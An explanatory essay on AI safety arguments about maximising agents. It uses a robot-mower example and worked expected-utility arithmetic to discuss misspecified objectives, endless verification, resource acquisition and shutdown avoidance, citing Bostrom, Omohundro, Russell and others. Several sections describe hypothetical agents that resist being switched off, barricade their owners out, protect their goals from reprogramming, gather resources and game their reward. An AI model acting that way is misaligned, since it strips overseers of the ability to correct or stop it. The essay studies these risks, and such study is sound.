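# Relentless optimisation: why an agent told to get as much as possible does not stop, and why that makes a misspecified goal dangerous

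## What it means for an agent to maximise, and where the argument comes from

In economics and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions based on what it expects them to cause. A maximiser is an agent that always takes the available action with the highest expected score on its objective. A long-running argument in AI safety concerns maximisers whose objective is fixed and slightly wrong. Such an agent has no reason to stop while any available action would raise its expected score, and it will give up things people care about for small gains in that score. The argument applies even if the machine is not malicious and wants nothing beyond its objective.

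### One instruction, several readings

Suppose the owner of a robot mower tells it to cut as much grass as possible. The garden has 300 square metres of lawn in front of the house and 500 behind, with a bed of tulips in the middle of the back lawn. A teenager given the same instruction would mow both lawns, go round the tulips and then stop. But a machine that maximises a number needs an exact definition of that number, and the owner's instruction fits several definitions.

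They might mean mowing this lawn once. In that case, the score cannot go above 800, and the mower can reach that in a day. Further mowing then adds nothing, leaving aside any doubt about whether it missed a corner.

They might instead mean the total area cut over the mower's working life, counting a square metre again each time the blades pass over it. Mowing the whole garden weekly for ten years scores about 416,000 square metres. Mowing it daily scores about 2.9 million, even though most passes cut almost no grass. This score has no natural ceiling, and a faster charger or mowing the neighbours' lawns would raise it further.

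They might instead mean the weight of the clippings. Daily mowing would then be a poor plan, because it yields very little. The mower would probably do better to let the grass grow tall, and to water and fertilise it if possible. The owner, who wanted a tidy garden, would be left with long grass.

So depending on how the same sentence is read, a mower should finish, carry on indefinitely, or wait. The problem the argument describes arises mostly under the open-ended readings, but it can also arise under the first, because a mower told to cut "this lawn, once" could still cut down the tulips.

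### Utility, expected utility and a small calculation

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, introduced the idea to AI researchers using the example of a machine that must choose between chess and checkers. When its goals compete, the machine needs a measure of how much each is worth. For a mower whose goal is read as maximising total area, the utility of an outcome is the number of square metres cut.

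Actions rarely lead to one certain outcome, so the agent needs an average. The expected utility of an action is the utility of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added up:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an action, o is a possible outcome, and P(o | a) is the probability of o if the agent takes action a. Suppose the mower's battery has one charge left today and it rained last night. On the front lawn, the mower is certain to cut 300 square metres. On the back lawn it can cut 500, but there is a one in five chance that it bogs down after 50. The expected utility of mowing the back lawn is 0.8 × 500 + 0.2 × 50 = 410, so a maximiser mows the back lawn.

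In a third plan, the mower drives straight across the tulip bed instead of round it, which saves enough charge to mow another 6 square metres if the ground holds. The expected area is 0.8 × 506 + 0.2 × 50 = 414.8 square metres, so a maximiser crosses the tulips. The expected gain is less than five square metres, but a maximiser would do the same for five square centimetres, because it picks the option with the highest expected value without checking whether the difference is worth having.

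In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, one of the most recent formal treatments of the argument, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) write the same rule for whole policies, meaning complete plans for how to act. They score only outcomes, regardless of how those outcomes came about. They call objectives of this kind consequentialist, and contrast them with objectives that judge the actions themselves, such as imitating what a human would do. They also have to assume that a best policy exists. If for every mowing plan there were another that cut one more square metre, "take the best plan" would not pick out any plan. A real machine avoids this problem because it compares a finite list of plans, at least one of which must have the highest score.

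The idea that an agent should maximise expected value is much older than computers. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* traces it to Antoine Arnauld, who proposed in 1662 that people should act to maximise the expected value of the outcome. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli replaced external value, typically money, with an internal quantity he called utility, and in 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory a set of axioms. Omohundro drew on those axioms to claim that an agent must behave as if it maximised expected utility or leave itself open to exploitation. The simplest case is a circular preference. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without ending up anywhere better by their own standards.

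The words "as if" matter because the theorem concerns patterns of choice, and an agent can satisfy it without storing a table of utilities. The theorem does not show that actual machines will come to satisfy it. For that, Omohundro relied on a further idea, that a system able to rewrite itself would look for its own inconsistencies and remove them where this took little enough effort.

### What the machine pursues and what the owner wanted

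The calculation above used the mower's numbers, but the owner would have ranked the third plan last. The objective is the quantity the agent pursues, and the intended goal is what the owner wants, including everything the owner never thought to mention. An objective is misspecified when it ranks some outcomes differently from the intended goal. Marklund and colleagues write r* for the designer's true reward function and r̂ for the proxy that the agent optimises in its place, and they assume that r* is too complex to write down exactly.

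Designers use proxies all the time, usually with good results. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety* mentions image classifiers, where "misclassify as few of these training images as possible" stands in for "classify any image correctly", and language models, where predicting the next word proved a powerful though imperfect proxy for giving sensible answers. But even in very simple settings, an agent can score well on the proxy without achieving the goal. DeepMind (2020) described a case in which researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face and was easier than picking the block up and placing it on the blue one.

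A misspecified objective can go unnoticed for a long time. The mower and its owner rank the front lawn and the back lawn the same way, so an owner who watched only that choice would think the machine well designed. Their rankings differ once the route across the tulips becomes an option. An agent that can find more options will, other things equal, find more that it and its owner rank differently.

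Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, complained in Edge that AI research works hard on methods of maximising but, like economics, takes the utility function as given from outside. On this view, improving a machine's ability to maximise does not necessarily improve its decisions. It could model the world perfectly and search brilliantly, but with the wrong utility function it could still do something any child would call stupid.

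### From paperclips to Russell's variables

The best-known illustration is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip example. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) uses it twice. The first passage argues that a superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the best human brains in practically every field) need not have human motives, and might have as its only goal "to manufacture as many paperclips as possible". In the second, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Retellings tend to keep the factories but leave out the well-meaning team's mistake, which is the part that also applies to ordinary engineering.

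In *The Basic AI Drives*, published in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence in February 2008, Omohundro (2007) argued that a harmless goal does not make a system harmless. Sufficiently advanced systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. The running example in the talk was a chess robot. Unless its makers were very careful, it would resist being switched off, copy itself to other machines and take resources, like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduces each drive to a single conditional. The one for resources is that if more of them help you play better chess, you should try to get more. Bostrom's paperclip machine turned planets into factories because its only goal was paperclips, and Omohundro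 gave a reason to expect something similar from machines with almost any goal.

Bostrom returned to the subject at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, lists ways he thought a very capable agent could go wrong while doing what its designers asked. One is perverse instantiation, as when an agent asked to make people smile manipulates their facial muscles directly. Another is infrastructure profusion, where the agent turns most available resources into equipment for its task at everyone else's expense. Bostrom thought that even a limit on the number of paperclips might not prevent this. According to the guide, he agrees with the objection that such a clever machine would know what its makers meant, but answers that this knowledge would not change its goal, which is to produce smiles.

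The same guide quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who said such stories project a "parochial alpha-male psychology" onto machines. Pinker objected that intelligence is a means of attaining goals, and that being smart is not the same as wanting something. He is right, but this weakens the argument less than it seems to, because the argument starts from the same premise. A mower whose goal is to cut as much grass as possible can move on to the neighbour's lawn without any desire for conquest, because there is more grass there.

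Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, put the point mathematically. When an objective depends on only k of a situation's n variables, an optimiser will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those, they may hate the solution. Russell compared this to the genie in the lamp and to King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." In the garden example, the objective includes the area cut but not the tulips, the noise at five in the morning or the electricity bill. In the fuller extract quoted in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk*, Russell presents imperfect values as the first half of the problem and Omohundro's point, a preference for survival and resources, as the second.

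Russell was right to qualify his claim with "often". According to *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, extremes are likely when the agent is driving some variable as high or as low as it will go, but this is much less obvious when a variable need only take some plausible value.

Other writers have used different goals. *Paperclip maximizer* describes a machine that eliminates cancer by vaporising all humans, and one that turns all available matter into computers to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. *Examples of Superintelligence Risk* (2017) collected several more, including one about digits of pi and one about a robot that covers the Earth in handwritten notes. It complained that they all seemed kind of silly, because each makes people ask why nobody just did something else, and sceptics then stop listening. That is a fair complaint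 about persuasion, but the mower example avoids some of it because people own mowers and a mower's failures can start small.

### The premises

Taken out of the stories, the argument has five premises.

1. The agent maximises. It takes whichever available action has the highest expected score on a fixed objective.
2. More is always available. Whatever the agent has done so far, some further action would raise the expected score.
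3. Resources help. Energy, materials, money, computing power or control over its surroundings would let the agent score higher.
4. The objective omits something that matters to people, and that thing sometimes stands in the way of a higher score.
5. The agent is capable enough to find and carry out the actions on which the omission makes a difference.

If all five premises hold, the agent keeps going, gathers what it can use, and sacrifices whatever its goal omits when doing so helps it get more of what it was told to maximise. A reader can doubt each premise separately.

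The mower shows that some of these premises can hold without the others. If its goal is read as "this lawn, once", the second premise fails, or nearly does. A mower from a garden centre has an objective that omits almost everything its owner values, but it is still safe around the neighbours because it cannot plan a way through a gate, so the fifth premise fails. Marklund and colleagues emphasise this point. In their example, a humanoid robot running on an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, whatever its objective. Catastrophe in their model comes from extraordinary competence, and they accept that most of the reward hacking in the earlier literature (systems scoring well in ways that defeat the purpose, as the Lego arm did) has been benign.

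Philosophers have started to examine related arguments premise by premise too. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) considers a six-step argument by Joe Carlsmith, which runs from the feasibility of powerful AI agents by 2070 to the permanent disempowerment of humanity, and questions the step where the machines seek power. Showing that power would help an agent reach its goals does not show that the agent will seek it. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other things matter too. Similarly, the third premise alone does little to show that the mower will come through the hedge just because the lawn next door would help. That conclusion also needs the first and fourth premises, which give the mower a single score and leave the neighbours out of it. Thorstad also notes, without pursuing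 the point, that it may not be obvious that artificial agents are well described as optimising goals at all, which is a doubt about the first premise.

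## Why a maximiser keeps going after the job is done

The first two premises, that the agent maximises and that it can always get more, together determine when it stops. After finishing the back lawn, the mower compares the best plan still open to it with the plan of switching itself off. If EU(halt) is the expected utility of switching off now, and EU(a) is the expected utility of carrying out plan a, the comparison comes down to one subtraction:

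ΔEU(a) = EU(a) − EU(halt)

This difference is the marginal expected utility of plan a, the extra expected score the plan would bring. The agent stops only when no available plan has a positive difference. A person's judgement that the job is finished affects when it stops only if the score reflects that judgement.

The comparison has to cover whole plans because a step that adds nothing itself can make later gains possible. Driving over the gravel path cuts no grass, but the mower will still cross it if there is uncut lawn on the far side.

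If all the agent's options would score exactly the same, it has no reason to prefer stopping to continuing, or the reverse. Suppose a mower is told to cut "this lawn, once" and is certain that it has cut all 800 square metres. It would score the same whether it parked or circled the garden until its battery died. Even a tiny penalty for moving would make parking score higher, but the designer has to include that penalty.

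### Diminishing returns

Making each extra square metre count for less than the one before, just as people value a second umbrella less than the first, may not make a maximiser stop. It keeps going as long as another square metre adds any value, and that added value can shrink for ever without reaching zero.

The table compares four ways of scoring a mower that has cut g square metres. In the last column, the mower also loses 0.0001 of utility for each square metre it cuts.

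| Utility | What the 801st square metre adds | If cutting is free | If each square metre costs 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g | 1 | never stops | never stops |
| ln g (the natural logarithm) | about 0.00125 | never stops | stops at 10,000 |
| g / (g + 800) | about 0.0003 | never stops | stops at about 2,030 |
| g / 800, capped at 1 | 0 | stops at 800 | stops at 800 |

With the logarithm, doubling the grass always adds ln 2, or about 0.69, whether the mower goes from 800 square metres to 1,600 or from 416,000 to 832,000. The score in the third row keeps rising as the mower cuts more, but it never reaches 1. It is 0.5 at 800 square metres, 0.99 at 80,000 and 0.999 at 800,000. So a bounded utility function can make the agent stop only if the agent can reach the bound.

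The last column shows what diminishing returns do achieve. They make the agent stop once there is a cost to weigh against the gain, whereas the linear mower in the first row ignores the same cost for ever, because each square metre brings in 1 and costs almost nothing. (The rows use different scales, so 0.0001 is not the same price in each, and the exact stopping points matter less than the pattern.)

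The shape of the curve also affects which gambles an agent will take. Suppose the mower can keep a safe total of 800, or take an even chance of ending up with 1,500 or 400. The linear mower gambles, because the gamble averages 950. The logarithmic mower declines, because it would lose more from halving its total than it would gain from nearly doubling it. *Superintelligence 12* lists risk-averse preferences, short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil among the things that should make an agent less interested in building up infrastructure.

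A bounded utility function can greatly change which gambles an agent accepts. Suppose the mower can choose between a secure lifetime total of 80,000 square metres and a bid for 8 million that leaves it with nothing if it fails. The linear mower would accept a failure risk of up to 99%. The mower in the third row would get 0.99 of its maximum possible score from the secure total, so it refuses the bid unless the risk is below about 1%. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, proposed something along these lines as a fallback. If nobody can make AI systems robustly safe, people might still reduce the danger by building systems whose demands they could satisfy with few resources. Such a system might never stop seeking more, but it would have little to gain from a fight.

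Discounting over time is another common way to limit an objective. The designer gives later grass less weight, for instance by taking off 1% for each day of delay, so that grass cut a year from now counts for less than 3% as much as grass cut today. Mowing 800 square metres a day for ever then has a finite total value of 80,000. Discounting makes the mower prefer to cut grass sooner, but it still goes out every day because each day's grass adds some value.

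Discounting can discourage long projects, though. Suppose the mower could spend ten days building a charger that doubles its daily area from then on. At a discount rate of 1% a day, building the charger is well worthwhile, because it raises the discounted total from 80,000 to about 145,000. At 10% a day it isn't, because the total would fall from 8,000 to about 5,600. How much protection discounting offers depends on the rate and on how quickly the agent can build things. John Danaher's commentary on *Superintelligence* for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies describes one of Bostrom's own examples as an AI that maximises the time-discounted total of its future reward signal. Bostrom still expected the AI to seize control of the signal and put all available resources into keeping it high.

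### A target it can reach but never be sure of

Capping the score at a level the mower can reach, as in the fourth row of the table, seems to solve the problem, because the mower should stop once it gets there. Similarly, someone worried about the paperclip machine might tell it to make just a million paperclips.

In his 2014 book, Bostrom argues that an agent told to make a million paperclips could keep going after making them because it would not be certain that it had. He first made the argument in his 2012 paper "The Superintelligent Will", using an agent whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips. In a passage quoted in *A Little Puzzle about Termination*, he writes that this agent could still pursue unlimited resources "if there were no relevant cost to the agent of doing so".

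An agent told to make a million paperclips can judge whether it has succeeded only from its camera images, tally and memories, any of which could be wrong. If it is what Bostrom calls "a sensible Bayesian agent", one that holds its beliefs as probabilities and revises them as evidence comes in, it will never give exactly zero probability to having failed. It can always do something to reduce that probability a little further, and because its objective contains nothing else, even a tiny reduction outweighs stopping. In Bostrom's book, the AI goes on making paperclips, and he also imagines it building a huge computer to look for some obscure way in which it might have failed.

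The wording of the order affects what the machine does. If the order is for *at least* a million paperclips, extra ones guard against a miscount, so the factory keeps running. If it is for *exactly* a million, any extra is a mistake, so the machine would put its effort into counting and would need sensors and computing power more than steel. Danaher mentions a range with an upper limit of 1.5 million, which would let the machine make extras as a safeguard up to that limit, but only count after reaching it.

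One illustration of the argument comes from Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom keeps pouring until the workshop floods. Eliezer Yudkowsky used the scene in a 2016 talk at Stanford, published as *AI Alignment* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, used it again in a talk at Google, published by MIRI as *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. Both gave the broom a utility of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. This function doesn't reward extra buckets. But if the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full and has resources to spare, it will look for ways to use them to raise that probability. Soares explained that the goal itself is bounded, but becomes open-ended because the broom maximises its *expected* utility.

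The broom could have several reasons to doubt that the cauldron is full. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* mentions a faulty camera and a corrupted memory. Soares added that the cauldron might leak, or that "full" might mean slightly above the brim. Looking at the cauldron again would not resolve that last doubt, because it is about what the instruction meant, but adding another bucket of water might.

Bostrom seems to think the risks remain significant however far-fetched the possibilities become. Danaher was unsure, and found it hard to say how far-fetched a possibility may be before people arguing about advanced AI should ignore it. The arithmetic at least partly answers this, because it shows how much a remote possibility is worth to the agent.

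### What a check is worth

Suppose the mower gets a utility of 1 if the lawn is mown and 0 otherwise. After its first pass, it is 99% sure that it has cut all the grass. It can then check, and each check removes 90% of the remaining doubt.

The first check cuts the doubt from 1% to 0.1%, which raises expected utility by 0.009. The second cuts it to 0.01% and adds 0.0009. Each later check adds a tenth as much as the one before. The gain is never zero, so if checks are free the mower never stops, even though all the checks it could ever make would add only 0.01 in total.

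Now suppose each check uses up 0.0001 of utility. The first two are still worth making, but the third would add only 0.00009. The mower therefore parks after two checks, with a remaining doubt of one in ten thousand.

Any cost above zero has this effect if it is the same for every check. The number of checks also grows slowly as the cost falls. Dividing the cost by ten adds one check, and dividing it by a million takes the mower from two checks to eight. So the version of the argument in which the checking never ends depends heavily on the condition in Bostrom's 2012 paper that there be no relevant cost.

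But a finite number of checks can still be far too many, or include one that uses far too much. If the mower has a 1% doubt, it would give up as much as 0.01 of utility for complete certainty. How much it will use to get that certainty depends on the penalties in its objective. If the designer subtracts a millionth of a unit of utility for each kilowatt-hour, the mower will use up to 10,000 kilowatt-hours making sure of one lawn, which is roughly what some houses use in a year.

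These numbers rest on the assumption that looking at the lawn is useful because the mower can go back and cut any patch it missed. Looking doesn't cut any grass, and averaged over the good and bad news the mower might get, weighted by how likely it thought each was, its confidence after looking is the same as before. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves a version of this for an agent about to act on a remembered fact that may be wrong. The agent can act, hold back, or check first. If the stakes are so low that it would act whatever the check showed, or so high that it would hold back either way, the check uses resources without any benefit.

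So endless checking, sometimes called over-verification, happens only if the agent is in doubt and can do something useful with the result. A machine that could count its paperclips but never make, move or destroy one would have no reason to count them again.

A real computer might end the process by accident. If the mower stores its confidence as an ordinary 64-bit number, the computer rounds that number to exactly 1 after about fifteen checks, and further checks appear to be worth nothing. This is not a reliable safeguard, because programmers often avoid such rounding by storing the logarithm of a small probability.

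### Where the cost comes from

The mower that stops after two checks does so because of the 0.0001, which is not part of the objective "1 for a mown lawn, 0 for anything else". The owner pays for the electricity and listens to the motor, but neither lowers the mower's score. A downside restrains a maximiser only if it is part of the objective or affects something the objective includes.

Research on reasoning with limited resources has long counted the resources an agent uses in thinking. *Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth* (2013) considers an agent whose best action, such as fighting or fleeing, depends on whether some logical formula is true. A theorem prover could eventually settle the formula, but the agent need not wait for it. The agent compares the expected utility of acting at once, given its current probability that the formula is true, with the expected value of exploring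 more possibilities first, and it acts if acting at once is better. This agent maximises expected utility as strictly as Bostrom's does, and it stops thinking because its calculation includes the resources that thinking uses.

*The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions* (2013) describes a paradox. If the quality of a solution depends partly on the resources spent finding it, then proving that a solution is the best possible uses up resources and makes the solution worse. The paper briefly mentions an idealised agent that gives no weight to the resources it uses, but sets it aside as "of little interest" and declines to call its behaviour goal-oriented. Bostrom's paperclip counter is such an agent, and a designer could build one simply by forgetting to penalise resource use.

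A designer can also set a budget. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) builds on the economist Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, which holds that real agents have limited information, computing power and time. It treats resource budgets and decisions about when to stop as parts of the same problem, how an agent should divide limited resources to pursue a goal. Many of the readers' suggestions under *Superintelligence 12* were also budgets, including caps on energy, processing cycles and the area the AI may touch.

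An energy cap and a penalty for each action lead to different behaviour. A mower with enough battery for five checks makes all five if it loses nothing by checking. If it loses 0.0001 per check, it makes two and parks with most of its battery left. The reader who suggested the energy cap wrote that it would "(somehow)" have to include all activity under the AI's control, which is difficult if the AI can get someone else to do the work.

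People usually stop checking because they have other things to do. Someone who goes back to see whether the front door is locked will rarely go back a fourth time if dinner is getting cold. Giving the mower more jobs would help too, because while the edges still need trimming, checking the lawn again delays that work. But if every job on the list has an end, the mower will eventually be nearly sure it has done them all, and further checks will no longer delay anything else. The mower also has to be willing to accept a little less certainty about one job to get on with another. In his talk, Yudkowsky mentions a point made by Peter Norvig, Russell's co-author on the AI textbook, about Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The First Law, against letting humans come to harm, outranks the others, and there is always some small chance of harm, so the other laws never affect what a robot does.

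Risk can also give an agent a reason to stop, even if it has only one job. A robot mower might damage the grass by making another pass, and a paperclip machine might lose a clip while recounting. If the chance of spoiling the result is larger than the doubt that a check would remove, the agent leaves things alone. This limits the agent less than it seems to, because the agent still has a reason to look for a safer way to check.

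Another possibility is to reward the agent for being switched off. In effect this penalises it for taking longer, which works in theory but requires a definition of "switched off". Yudkowsky remarked in 2016 that the field did not have a utility function for "do nothing". Soares described how an agent might meet the technical definition of suspension while a helper it had built went on filling the cauldron.

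### Deadlines

The objective may need a time limit more than it needs a penalty on using resources. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent that wants only to fetch someone a quart of milk from the shop "as soon as possible". It would be irrational for this agent to improve its own mind or hoard resources, because that would delay the milk. The example is a small part of a wider critique of the idea that most agents would seek the same things. Gallow is right about this example, because any delay makes the agent do worse on its objective.

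"As soon as possible" gives the agent a reason to hurry until it has delivered the milk, but no reason to stop afterwards. Suppose the milk is worth 1 if it arrives immediately and loses 1% of its remaining value each minute. The agent delivers it after 20 minutes and is 99% sure that it brought the right carton to the right house. If it made a mistake, a second delivery at minute 41 would still be worth about 0.66, so a check that would catch nine mistakes in ten is worth about 0.006. Checking can't delay a successful first delivery, because that has already happened. Later checks are worth less and less, but the agent keeps making them if they have no downside.

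"Within the next ten minutes" is better. Once the ten minutes are over, a new delivery would score nothing, so a check could not lead to any useful repair. The agent still cannot be completely certain of its clock, and if checking carries no penalty, even a tiny chance that time remains would justify another check. This problem is smaller than the original one, because the doubt about the clock shrinks while the agent does nothing, and almost any penalty would stop it from checking.

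A deadline does not restrain what an agent does before it. Arbital defines a task as a goal that an agent can achieve as fully as possible within a bounded part of space, for a limited time and *with a limited amount of effort*. In its version of the broom example, the broom is told to fill the cauldron before 1 pm. That goal is limited in space and time, and its utility cannot exceed 1. But the broom can keep finding plans that take more effort and are slightly more likely to succeed, so it works as hard as it can until 1 pm. Arbital's remedy is to accept any plan that is at least 95% likely to work, which is a form of satisficing. This would still permit the broom to flood the workshop, since that also fills the cauldron, and it would not restrict what the broom does after 1 pm.

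How much harm an agent can do in the time available depends on its capabilities. In ten minutes, a garden mower can go over a few strips again, while software with access to the owner's bank account could hire twenty gardeners.

A deadline can even create a new problem. A mower with no time limit has no reason to prefer cutting across the tulips to going round them, because both routes lead to the same mown lawn. But if it has to finish by one o'clock, and going round gives it a 97% chance of finishing in time while going across gives it 98%, a mower that maximises its chance of success will go across.

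When the deadline passes, the agent has no reason to undo its changes. If the mower blocked the garden gate at noon to keep the children off the grass, the gate stays blocked after the one o'clock deadline, because unblocking it scores the same as any other action.

A less obvious idea is to repeat the target. An agent told to make exactly ten million paperclips *every year* has to be able to keep making them. Turning the planet into a counting machine might make this year's total very slightly more certain, but it might also provoke people to fight back or cause some disaster that stops production. Those dangers are probably much larger than the chance that thousands of recounts all missed the same error, so the agent would have a reason to stop checking that it lacks with a single target.

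A small risk attached to each extra check could make the mower stop. Suppose it has 500 Saturdays ahead of it and gets a utility of 1 for each Saturday on which it mows the lawn. Each extra check carries a one-in-a-million chance that the annoyed owner gets rid of it, an expected loss of about 500 × 0.000001 = 0.0005. The second check adds 0.0009 to expected utility, which is more than the expected loss, so the mower makes it. The third would add only 0.00009, so the mower parks instead.

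But a target of 500 Saturdays also gives the agent more reason to protect its ability to mow. Suppose a locked fence would raise the chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point each week. The fence would add 0.001 expected successful mowings over one Saturday and 0.5 over 500. Spare parts, a private power supply and a way to stop the owner from disposing of the agent become more attractive in the same proportion. The argument for repeated targets also assumes that the agent expects resistance to be dangerous. An agent strong enough to disregard human resistance would have much less reason to hold back, but just as much reason to invest in these protections. A repeated target probably does reduce excessive recounting, but it is much less clear that it makes the agent safer overall.

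A sensible goal for the whole machine may not be enough, because its parts can have goals of their own. Arbital and Soares both warn about a subprocess that tries to improve memory use as far as possible. Similarly, a mower could stop after mowing one lawn while its battery manager, scored on hours of charge in reserve, kept seeking more charge.

### Whether a cleverer agent would know when to stop

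An agent can be almost certain that it has finished and still keep going, though people often expect intelligence to prevent this. After two checks, the mower is 99.99% sure that it has finished, and it is right. A more intelligent mower would better estimate how much each plan would add, but it would still act whenever one of those estimates was above zero.

Intelligence can make an agent stop earlier or later by changing what it is able to do. If the penalty for each check stays at 0.0001 but a smarter mower has a check that removes 99.9% of the doubt, its first check is worth 0.00999 and its second only about 0.00001, so it stops after one check instead of two. A mower that instead found a way to cut the old check's penalty to a millionth would make eight. Another might discover a new option, such as hiring gardeners.

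Gallow doubts the common claim that a superintelligence will have lower costs and so would pursue things that people don't bother with. Gallow's reason is that "a cost is something you don't want", so a claim about an agent's costs is partly a claim about its desires, which intelligence does not determine. This seems right about how much the agent minds using a kilowatt-hour, but it is less convincing about how many it needs, since a cleverer machine can often do the same job with fewer, whatever it wants.

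Two mowers could have the same software for seeing, planning and predicting, but only one might have an objective that subtracts something for battery use. That mower would make its two checks and return to the shed, while the other would still be going over the lawn the next morning, despite calculating that it had almost certainly finished.

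## Why it gathers resources it was never asked to gather

The third premise, that resources help, explains why an agent told to cut as much grass as possible has a reason to get mowers, land and money. These are instrumental goals, things an agent seeks only because they help it achieve something else. Nobody has to program them in, because a maximiser compares whole plans, and some plans that start with gathering resources end with more grass cut.

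### A second mower

Suppose the mower cuts 100 square metres an hour, and its score counts everything cut by any machine it controls. It can get a second mower of the same kind, but this takes two hours, during which it cuts nothing. With T hours left, the two plans score:

- cutting alone: 100 × T
- getting the second mower first: 200 × (T − 2)

The second plan scores higher only if T is more than four. With three hours left, it would score 200 against the first plan's 300, so the mower cuts the lawn alone. With ten hours left, it would score 1,600 against 1,000, so the mower fetches its helper. In general, a helper that takes c hours to obtain is worth fetching when more than 2c hours remain.

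The same test applies to the next helper. Each trip takes the first mower off the grass for two hours, and each new machine then cuts until the job ends. In a ten-hour job, the first mower should therefore spend six hours fetching three others, which brings the total area cut to 2,200 square metres. A fourth trip would gain nothing, because the new machine would cut for only two hours, the same time the first mower lost fetching it. If the new mowers could also fetch others, the fleet would double every two hours. It would reach eight machines after six hours and cut 3,200 square metres in the remaining four.

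An agent has reason to get more of whatever limits its score. Suppose the score counts each square metre of mown lawn at most once a day. One mower finishes the garden's 800 square metres in eight hours, so a second mower would not raise the score, but more lawn would. If the agent can spend money, it can buy whichever is scarce, so money is worth having even before the agent knows what it will run short of.

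### Why it would avoid the off switch

The same arithmetic puts a value on staying switched on. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the owner, tired of the noise, will switch the mower off halfway through a ten-hour job. Working alone, it expects to cut

0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 500 = 950 square metres.

Without the risk it would cut 1,000 square metres, so removing the risk is worth 50 square metres, or half an hour's mowing. A maximiser will spend up to that long removing it.

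Nothing in that figure determines how the mower should go about it. If it can keep the owner happy by leaving the strip under the bedroom window until last, which takes no extra time, that beats spending ten minutes barricading the gate. If the barricade is quicker, the barricade wins. The mower doesn't fear the switch either. If the owner wanted to turn it off for five minutes to sharpen its blades, and sharp blades cut a fifth faster, it would do better to cooperate. (An agent that is unsure what its owner wants may also have reason to allow a shutdown, as in a model called the off-switch game, but this mower has a fixed score and no such doubt.)

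An agent that has spent time gathering resources has more to lose from a shutdown than one that went straight to work. In the plan with three extra mowers, if the whole fleet were shut down after five hours, it would have cut only 400 of a possible 2,200 square metres. The same 10% risk of shutdown would then reduce the expected area cut by 180 square metres instead of 50.

Reprogramming the mower to trim hedges would leave as much grass uncut as switching it off at the same moment, which suggests that it should also protect its goal. Philosophers disagree about whether this follows. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. The grass calculation assumes only that, while the mower still has its present score, it uses that score to rank the plan of letting someone change the score.

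### More options can't hurt, if they are free

Omohundro and Bostrom generalised from cases like these. Bostrom's version, the instrumental convergence thesis, holds that certain means, such as survival and resources, would help with a very wide range of final goals, so that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Several researchers have since tried to prove something of the kind, and the simplest result takes one line. If A is the set of plans an agent has now and B is a set of extra ones, then

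max EU over A and B together ≥ max EU over A alone.

Extra resources can't make an agent's best plan worse, because the agent can always ignore them. A mower with a spare machine in the shed, for example, can leave it there.

Tarsney (2025) built on this in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, which describes an agent's position by the full range of probabilities it could give to the possible outcomes. One position confers more power than another if its range includes all of the other's and more. An agent whose utility function is drawn at random, with no outcome favoured over another, is more likely to choose the more powerful of two such positions. If the extra power extends the range in every direction, so that the agent could do better whatever it wanted, it chooses that position with probability 1.

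Survival fits this description fairly well. After a permanent shutdown, the agent's only possible future is one in which it does nothing, and it could usually have brought about the same future by doing nothing while still running. Free information also fits, because the agent can disregard it. All-purpose resources such as money or computing power fit if they help with any goal, an assumption that Tarsney admits involves "quite a bit of idealization".

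The weak point is the word "free". Fetching the second mower took two hours, so it was not worth it with less than four hours left. Gallow adds that more options take longer to think through, and that having more options than other people can breed resentment. Tarsney similarly concedes that nearly every real choice closes off some possibilities while opening others, so one real option will rarely include every possibility that another offers.

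### Using up a place it has no interest in

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, use a mathematical model to test the common reply to the paperclip story that a machine with no interest in people would leave them alone. Their model universe consists of separate regions. The agent can act in each region, its available actions depend on the resources it puts there, and some actions yield new resources. Its utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the regions' final states, and it follows the best strategy available. It is indifferent to a region if it assigns the same utility to every final state of that region.

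A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region that returns all the resources it borrows and produces extra, just as solar panels eventually generate more energy than it took to make them. Suppose an agent is indifferent to a region that offers a cheap lunch, and the extra resources would let it do better elsewhere than it could with no outside resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that every optimal strategy then takes resources from that region. The result still holds if the agent cares about the region a little, as long as it gains more elsewhere than the most it could lose in that region.

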